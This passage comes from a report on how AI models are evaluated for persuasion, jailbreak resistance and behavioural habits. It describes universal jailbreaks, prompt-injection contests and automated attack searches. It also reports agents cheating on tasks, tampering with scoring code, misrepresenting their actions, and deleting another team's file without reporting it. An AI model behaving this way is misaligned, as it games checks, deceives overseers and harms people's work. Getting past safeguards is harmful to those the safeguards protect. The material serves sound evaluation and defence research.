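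Hacking tests have a different weakness, because AISI's ranges have no defenders. In a real company, security staff or software might notice an intruder and cut off its access, so an agent that completes "The Last Ones" might fail against a well-protected network of the same size. AISI accepts that its evidence does not show how models would perform against defended systems, and is adding active defences to its ranges. It also expects that models would have done better with more than 100 million tokens, so the token limit makes them look less dangerous than they are, while the lack of defenders makes them look more dangerous. The published results do not show which effect is larger.

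### Cheating and uncertain human times

An agent can get a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding the answer in a file the tester forgot to remove. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to exploit such loopholes. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with explicit rules, and all five tried forbidden shortcuts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

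METR looks for cheating by searching the records of runs with keywords, with language models and by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. In its January update, METR also repaired or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. A cheat that reviewers miss makes the model look more capable than it is. But counting every cheat as a failure can make the model look less capable than it is, because it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Closing the loophole and repeating the run would show whether it can.

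The human completion times are a further source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it would be for a typical person, since some people fail. Accounting for failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons could also be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's participants were unusually fast or slow as a group, so a 12-hour horizon could be from about five to 28 hours.

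The doubling time is much more stable, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same.

An error that affects some task lengths more than others could still distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a flexible curve to the relationship between how long tasks take people and how difficult they are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates rose from about six minutes for GPT-4o to about an hour for Claude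 3.7 Sonnet, and much of that rise was within the two-to-30-minute range, where progress was easiest.

ErnestScribbler could not test for another error that would affect some tasks more than others. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest participants, who would have finished them faster than a typical expert. METR would then have underestimated the length of the longest tasks, and its chart would show horizons growing more slowly than they have.

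## How is the power to persuade people measured?

A scoring program cannot check whether an argument has changed someone's mind the way it can check whether an agent has captured a flag. Researchers therefore measure persuasion through trials with people, as biosecurity researchers do to measure uplift. They use the model through an endpoint and take their measurements from the participants.

### The standard experiment

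A typical trial has four steps:

1. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, such as a political proposal, from 0 to 100.
2. Software assigns them to groups at random. One group talks to a model that has instructions to argue for the statement. Another may read a fixed persuasive message. A control group usually chats with a model about something unrelated.
3. Everyone rates the statement again.
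4. Weeks or months later, the researchers ask some of the participants once more.

The persuasive effect is a difference between two averages:

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

If the average rating is 62 in the treatment group and 52 in the control group, the effect is 10 percentage points. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or a few people by much more, so the effect does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. The control group is necessary because people also change their ratings for other reasons, such as having had time to think.

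Comparing two methods of persuasion takes far more people than showing that one of them works. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two groups of 500 people each has a margin of error of about 2.5 points (1.96 × 20 × √(2/500)). That is precise enough to detect a 10-point effect, but not a half-point difference between two prompts.

### What makes a model more persuasive

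In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political positions with 76,977 adults in the UK. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking to GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points further. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained a month later.

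The researchers then varied the model, its instructions and its training. These comparisons needed different kinds of access.

| Change | Gain in points | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt asking for facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 | Any endpoint |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 | Endpoints to both versions |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training, with later training held constant | 1.8 | Open models that the researchers could train |
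| Training open models on successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) | Open models that the researchers could train |
| A second model choosing the best reply, with open models | 2.3 | Several replies per turn, and a second model that the researchers could train |
| The same method with closed models | 0.6 | As above |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | Any endpoint, for the simplest version |

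With the reply-choosing method, a tester can make the persuader more effective without changing the model itself. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies. The second model, which had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would persuade the person most, and the software sent that one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

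Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained the second model, a version of GPT-4o, through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, so they did not need its weights. But to compare model sizes fairly, they had to give a range of open models identical training. Developers had trained the closed models in different ways, and the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among those models.

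### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The most persuasive prompts and models produced the most checkable claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 of these per conversation when prompted to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. But only 62% of its claims were accurate with the facts prompt, compared with 78% with the others. Across the study, a model with web search rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

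False claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, said in *Scientific American*'s "AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion" that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts making things up.

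Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated that combining the most effective settings would produce an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

### Conversations before elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* the same day, tested whether models could move voters in real elections. They recruited 2,306 people before the 2024 US presidential election, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Science in Poland reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These effects were about four times as large as those of traditional advertising in the two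 previous elections.

The effect was nearly three times as strong among some 1,500 Canadians, and it was also larger among 2,100 people in Poland. The largest shift came from about 500 conversations on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. The conversations about Trump and Harris moved people least, possibly because most Americans already knew a great deal about both candidates. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although they were instructed to stick to facts.

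### Models against skilled persuaders

A 10-point effect is hard to interpret without knowing how large an effect a human persuader would have in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with human persuaders. In four experiments with 6,923 participants, people exchanged messages with one or the other, without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table covers the experiments on political attitudes.

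| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

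The AI lost its advantage and only tied with the coached debaters when the researchers shortened its messages and delayed its replies. Before the change, debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. The researchers needed no special access to make the change, since a prompt controlled the length and their own software added the delay. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, which fits the idea that the AI wins by supplying more information. But its replies also became shorter and slower, so the result does not prove that the claims themselves made the difference.

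Both effects had mostly faded when 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

People can agree with a cause without acting on it, so another of the four experiments measured donations. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

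In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Of eight prompts, the one asking for facts about the issue raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, although it had been among the best at changing opinions. A prompt that combined all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

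Across experimental conditions, the researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing. This evidence is limited because one experiment had only 15 conditions and the other had eight. With 15 conditions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The reversed ranking of the factual prompt is still a good reason to measure actions directly.

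Google DeepMind researchers also separate persuasion by evidence from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model argued about public policy, investments or food supplements, and the control group read one-sided information cards instead.

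In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when its prompt asked for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when the prompt gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the more manipulative version was often no better at changing beliefs or behaviour, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting manipulative tactics therefore shows how often the model uses them, but not how well they work. Results also varied by topic and country, with India differing from the UK and the US on most measures.

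### Replacing the person with a model

Trials with people are slow, and some would be unethical, such as testing whether a model can talk volunteers into joining a terrorist group. Automated tests avoid both problems by using a second model to play the person being persuaded.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) presents the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a test covering 600 topics, from harmless facts to mass murder. The model under test is told to persuade a sceptical user, played by GPT-4o, and another copy of GPT-4o judges whether each message attempts to persuade. A full run through an API takes about ten minutes. The judge agreed with human labels 84% of the time but could not reliably grade how strong an attempt was.

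GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated user on 59 of 100 clearly harmful topics. When asked instead to help carry out the same acts, it refused every time. Its refusal training evidently covered direct help much better than persuasion. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's API in a way that got past the company's checks on training data. Its refusal rate fell from between 9% and 39%, depending on the type of harm, to 2% or less. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

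This test measures willingness, so it matters little that the user is simulated. It matters more when testers want to know whether persuasion succeeds. In two OpenAI tests that Kowal and colleagues describe, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to donate money or say a particular word. A high score means that the first model can influence the second, but people may respond differently. Simulated users can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in those with real people.

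Automated tests are useful for checking every new version of a model and for topics too dangerous to try on people, but only human trials can measure the size of an effect on people.

### How far the results apply to real campaigns

The most serious objection to the human trials is that participants were paid for their attention, whereas a campaign has to get people to start a conversation and stay in it. Participants in the *Science* study could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average, but they had already signed up for a paid survey. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that differences in how many people see a message tend to matter more than differences in how persuasive it is.

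Most participants also had only brief conversations with a stranger. Friends, doctors or politicians might be more persuasive than the experts in the trial, particularly face to face. These trials did not test whether repeated conversations with a chatbot would persuade people further or stop having any effect.

People may also resist a persuader they distrust. In an experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when people perceived it as biased. Knowing that a machine is arguing may not be enough to make people resist, since participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

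*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring a message to its reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The tailoring result fits the tiny gain in the *Science* study. The conversation result conflicts with that study, though a smaller trial could easily miss an advantage of about three points.

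### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025. Developers disagree about whether these frameworks should cover persuasion. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and autonomy. In April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion there and said it would handle the risk in other ways, including restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, included results on harmful manipulation in its November 2025 safety framework report on Gemini 3 Pro.

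The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers cannot ethically cause such harm in an experiment, so they measure small changes in belief and behaviour.

A threshold for persuasion is hard to set. A developer can say that helping a novice make a known weapon is unacceptable, but a 13-point shift in a trial could come from a charity appeal or a disinformation campaign. The harm depends on the cause being promoted, the accuracy of the claims and the number of people reached, none of which is a property of the model alone. This supports OpenAI's choice to rely on rules about use.

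However, OpenAI made that choice six months before Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues began the experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders. Usage rules also could not stop someone from running a small open-weight model with a system that chooses its replies, like the one in the *Science* study.

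## How is resistance to misuse red-teamed by query alone?

Red-teamers test a model's safeguards against misuse by trying to get help that the developer forbids, such as instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack. An attacker using a closed model can send it inputs and read its outputs, but cannot see or change its internals. A tester with an endpoint has the same access, so an attacker could also find and use any jailbreak that the tester finds.

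Red-teaming by query alone does not exactly reproduce the conditions attackers work under. Attackers have no deadline, while Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some attackers may also be customers who can fine-tune a model through an API, which inference-only testing does not cover.

### Testing the model and testing the system

A red-teamer can attack the model alone or the whole system that customers use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model is trained to refuse some requests. Classifiers monitor its activations as it writes and can pause a reply. Another classifier flags conversations about biology or hacking, and a second model checks those and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI also reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger the monitoring, and can restrict or ban them.

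If refusal training stopped 94% of harmful requests and the monitor caught 95% of the rest, 0.3% would get through (0.06 × 0.05). The first two rates are close to OpenAI's figures for biology, but OpenAI measured those on different test sets. The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently, and an attacker will look for inputs that defeat both. OpenAI trains the layers separately to make shared failures less likely.

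In OpenAI's own testing, the results for one jailbreak depended heavily on whether the target included safeguards. The company measured the share of hacking tasks from the CyberGym benchmark that an attacker could complete using the jailbreak. The share was 83.0% with blocking switched off, almost the same as for the model without a jailbreak (83.6%), and 10.0% with the safeguards on. It fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, though that result applies only to this jailbreak.

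Outside testers usually cannot examine the filters separately, as Casper and colleagues point out. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave AISI and four private red-teaming organisations an endpoint that also returned the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts. The testers still worked by sending queries. Real attackers would not get this feedback, so they would probably need longer to find the same weaknesses.

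### Expert red-teamers

Experts usually look for a universal jailbreak, which works on many harmful requests without a redesign for each one. The UK AI Security Institute has found one for every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the effort varies widely. For two models released six months apart, getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one and more than seven hours on the other.

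That increase does not apply to all models or all requests. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of AISI, reports that jailbreaking the latest models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Jailbreaks for requests outside the areas that developers protect most can take about 10 minutes. A model can therefore have strong protection against biological misuse and still produce abusive text after a little effort from the user.

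AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. AISI also found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of GPT-5.6 testing. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it knew about before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

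### Bounties for breaking Anthropic's filters

A developer can recruit more people by paying for successful attacks. Anthropic did this for its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained using a written set of rules about allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that participants received ten questions related to CBRN weapons, chosen so that the answers would not be dangerous. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and asked them to find a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and concluded that the classifiers had protected the model.

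Further testing did find jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used eight questions to compare the earlier design with newer ones. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the eight questions, it elicited answers at least half as thorough as those of a model without safeguards.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
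|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate filters for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| One filter that reads input and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter, with a cheap check before a thorough one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |

The newer designs look about twice as robust, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable per query, the newer one would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards before testing the two-stage filter. For the single filter, time to discovery is stronger evidence of improvement. Its one complete jailbreak took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the earlier design's four.

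The final version added classifiers that use the model's activations. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no participant found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. A filter that blocked everything would also pass this test, so the researchers ran the final version on ordinary traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the original system.

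### Public competitions

Competitions bring in many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan and AISI ran for a month in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models, and participants did not know which one they were attacking. They competed for $171,800 in prizes. AI judges scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to experts at AISI.

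Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The success rate per user session was higher, at 12.7%, presumably because one session could include several attempts. The rate per forbidden behaviour was 100%, since every model eventually failed on every behaviour it faced. This last rate matters most to a company whose agent will face thousands of attackers, because one success can be enough to do harm.

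In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. These attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The attacker does not need access to the victim's conversation and can rehearse on their own account, so testing through an endpoint suits this threat too.

The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attempt per behaviour was enough to make a model break the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and ten attempts were enough for nearly all of them on most models. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, these figures reflect what someone with a collection of proven attacks could do, not what a beginner could. More capable models were not much safer.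 In the UK AI Security Institute's analysis, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

Gray Swan has since held such contests regularly, including six between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. It launched its largest, with $300,000 in prizes, in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that in the first contest, in 2024, skilled participants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and attacking agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people can do it. The public contests use only models with safeguards on, while Gray Swan's private contests sometimes give vetted participants access to unprotected models.

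### Automated search

Software can try far more attacks than people can. In a typical set-up, one model proposes an input, the target replies and another model grades the reply. An adaptive search uses the grade to improve the next proposal. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, the equivalent of running one Nvidia A100 chip for 80 years.

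A simpler search tries a fixed collection of attacks without adapting to the replies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare four models in July 2026. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and recombined them into 1,500 attacks. Software chose the components at random for 1,000 of these, and an experienced red-teamer chose them for the other 500. To save money, the researchers first tried every attack on a few requests and kept only those that worked on at least half. They finally tested the remaining attacks on 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area.

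| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the cost estimates measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what someone would pay for one. They assume an attacker who already has the researchers' toolkit and searches at random. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks worked, compared with 6% of the random ones, so a skilled attacker might need only one or two tries.

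### Deciding what counts as success

A grader that checks only for refusals overcounts successful attacks, because a model may agree to help and then give an answer that is vague, wrong or about something harmless. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly and colleagues, also scores how specific and convincing an answer is.

Newer graders check the content in more detail. Anthropic's checks a reply against a list of the details a harmful answer would need and compares the result with that of an unprotected model. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details. Their team then labelled 600 replies by hand and found that the automated graders had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

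Errors of this size can distort comparisons between models. If a well-defended model gave harmful answers to 10 of 1,000 attacks, these graders would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 990 replies as harmful. The measured success rate would be about 3% instead of 1%. If a badly defended model gave 500 harmful answers, the measured rate would be about 39% instead of 50%. The gap between the two models would therefore look much smaller than it was.

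Requiring success on 75% of requests guards against scattered false alarms, but makes missed successes more important. At the average error rates, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured 75%:

(0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 0.98

The real requirement is probably less strict, because graders are more likely to miss borderline answers than complete ones. Still, some jailbreaks useful to an attacker may have fallen short of the threshold.

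### Effort, breadth and quality

Even with perfect grading, a success rate depends on which attacks the tester includes. Adding a thousand hopeless attacks would lower it without making the model safer. Testers can avoid this problem by measuring the effort needed to find the first working jailbreak, in hours, queries or money, though the result depends on their skill and on what the developer tells them. The number of queries is especially informative when a developer monitors accounts, because someone who needs 100,000 suspicious queries to find a jailbreak gives the developer many chances to notice.

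A jailbreak's breadth matters because a serious misuse project involves many connected questions, and a jailbreak that gets one answer may not work on the next. Anthropic and Timm and colleagues therefore focused on universal jailbreaks. But a developer also needs to know about narrow failures, since a single dangerous answer could supply the one step an attacker was missing.

The quality of a jailbroken model's answers matters because some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark in normal use, but only 49% and 32.3% under two different jailbreaks. An attacker might therefore get past the filters and still receive bad advice. The jailbreak in the CyberGym test of GPT-5.6, however, lowered the model's score by less than one percentage point.

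### When testers find nothing

If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Timm and colleagues calculated that their attack components could form more than 100 million attacks, so roughly 300,000 of them might work on a model that resisted all 1,000. The team also left out adaptive attacks, which can be more powerful.

Red-teaming results depend heavily on the method. AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round, while the fixed collection of attacks produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible because AISI had more information and tested the system before OpenAI made its last fixes. Similarly, bounty participants found no complete jailbreak for Anthropic's two-stage filter, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

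Account monitoring may lead the developer to ban a tester's ordinary account before the test is finished, and rate limits can keep the sample too small for reliable statistics. If the developer exempts the tester from bans, the test can continue but no longer shows whether bans would have stopped an attacker. Testers without an agreement also have no safe and reliable way to report what they find, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

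Some failures are also hard to find by query. Casper and colleagues argue that gradient-based attacks are better at finding rare, unusual failures. An outside attacker cannot use a closed model's gradients, but anyone who learns of an input found that way can send it through an ordinary account. Developers therefore have reason to run gradient-based searches themselves, or to let testers run them, even if they expect attackers to have only an endpoint.

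### Why open-weight models need a different test

An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove its refusals and run it without filters instead of having to get past these safeguards. Query-based red-teaming can still test a company's hosted version of the model, but it provides little evidence of what someone could do with the weights.

Testers therefore have to measure what the model can do without its refusals. If it has a dangerous ability, the developer can withhold the weights or try to prevent the model from learning that ability. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can prevent such learning while preserving useful abilities, though it is still unclear how well this works in practice.

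## How are a model's habits and consistency tested?

Testers study a model's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do) and its behavioural robustness, which is how consistently it behaves when irrelevant features of the input change. Red-teamers look for the worst reply a determined attacker can get, but here testers look for faults that can affect ordinary users, such as flattering them, misreporting its own work, or giving different advice to someone who makes spelling mistakes.

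These tests, like red-teaming, need only an endpoint. The main difference is how testers choose the inputs. A red-teamer keeps changing an input until the model fails, while a tester measuring ordinary variation picks the changes before seeing any replies, then counts how often the model's behavior changes.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a paired-input test, the tester writes two versions of a prompt that differ in one feature that should not matter, such as wording, layout, language or the opinion the user expresses. The tester sends both to the model and sorts the replies into classes, such as "approved" and "did not approve".

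Because a model draws its words at random, two replies can differ even when the prompts are identical. The tester therefore sends each version many times and subtracts this background variation:

excess change rate = D(A, B) − ½ [D(A, A) + D(B, B)]

D(A, B) is the chance that a reply to version A and a reply to version B fall into different classes. D(A, A) is the same chance for two separate replies to version A, and D(B, B) is the same chance for two separate replies to version B.

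Suppose a tester uses two versions of a prompt to ask a model whether a business plan is sound. Version A is neutral, and in version B the user says they love the plan. The model approves the plan in 20% of its replies to A and 60% of its replies to B.

D(A, B) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56

D(A, A) = 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

D(B, B) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

excess change rate = 0.56 − 0.40 = 0.16

Sending the same prompt twice would produce different verdicts 40% of the time, on average. A tester who sent each version of the prompt once would have a 56% chance of seeing the verdict change, and might mistake random variation for an effect of the user's opinion.

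With two classes, the excess equals the square of the difference between the two rates, here (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16. For a single pair, reporting that the opinion raised approval by 40 percentage points is simpler. With 50 replies to each version, the margin of error would be about 18 points. The squared measure is more useful across many prompts, because changes in opposite directions do not cancel out. If the user's enthusiasm raised approval by 40 points for half the plans and lowered it by 40 for the rest, the average difference would be zero, but the average excess would still be 0.16.

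Log-probabilities can replace repeated requests when the model answers immediately with one word. They help less when the model reasons first, because the answer's log-probability then applies only to the reasoning in that run, and the model might reason differently in another.

Testers also have to make sure the feature is irrelevant. A translation can change a question's meaning, and an expert user's opinion may be good evidence.

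### Checks that need no answer key

Testers can find some errors without knowing the right answer. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance of not passing, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Consistent probabilities must satisfy rules such as these:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A consistent model should rate an event at least as likely to happen by 2030 as by 2028, and should prefer the same one of two essays when their order is reversed. The tester asks each question in a new conversation, so that the model cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first, and averages several replies to reduce random variation.

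These checks are useful for forecasts and questions that the testers cannot answer themselves. They can prove that a model is wrong but not that it is right, since a model that answered "50%" to every question would satisfy both rules.

### Flattery and false reports

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The simplest test compares the model's responses to two users, one who claims that a statement is true and another who claims that it is false. Questions with known answers are easiest to score, because the tester can see whether the model gave up a correct answer to agree with the user.

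Deception is harder to identify because a false statement may be an honest mistake, so testers need evidence that the model had the correct information. In an agent test, the scaffold's log provides some evidence, since testers can compare the actions it records with what the model later told the user. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that Grok 4 often took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned, and that it did this more often than any other model in the comparison.

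Asking a model whether it broke the rules is less reliable. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models that had tried to cheat on its hacking tasks, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Even models that acknowledged what they had done often said it was allowed, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

### Cheating on tasks

Researchers call cheating on tasks "reward hacking". *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces it to training, which reinforces outputs that score well on imperfect measures of what people want. For example, training may reward a model for passing a set of tests, when people want a program that works. Capability testers try to remove cheating from their scores, but testers who study a model's habits want to know how often it happens.

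To test whether a model cheats, researchers give it tasks with a shortcut available. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks in which they could skip a verification step, work out the answer from stray information or tamper with the scoring code. Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, used programming problems and looked for cheating by running hidden tests on the finished program, checking whether the agent had edited the test files, and having a language model judge the run. The judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

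*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts so that software, rather than a judge, can record every use of them, but an agent may also find a shortcut that nobody planted.

Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK institute found rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. With an ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, contrasts this with an audit by the US standards agency NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of its records from the Cybench hacking benchmark. The studies used different models and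 counted different things, so the differences between their rates don't show a trend.

Kouremetis also ran the same tasks with two stricter prompts. The stricter of the two listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, a drop much too large to be chance with about 500 runs per prompt. However, some models switched from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure. Four models appeared to cheat more after a warning, but this is weak evidence. The study's 1,518 runs work out at one per model, task and prompt, so it did not measure how much each model's behavior varies between identical runs.

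In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used paired designs to study whether agents copy each other's cheating. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six models. Some experiments changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with a baseline of 32% for agents that had seen an empty record, so exposure raised the rate by 38 percentage points.

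### Gray Swan's comparison of current models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

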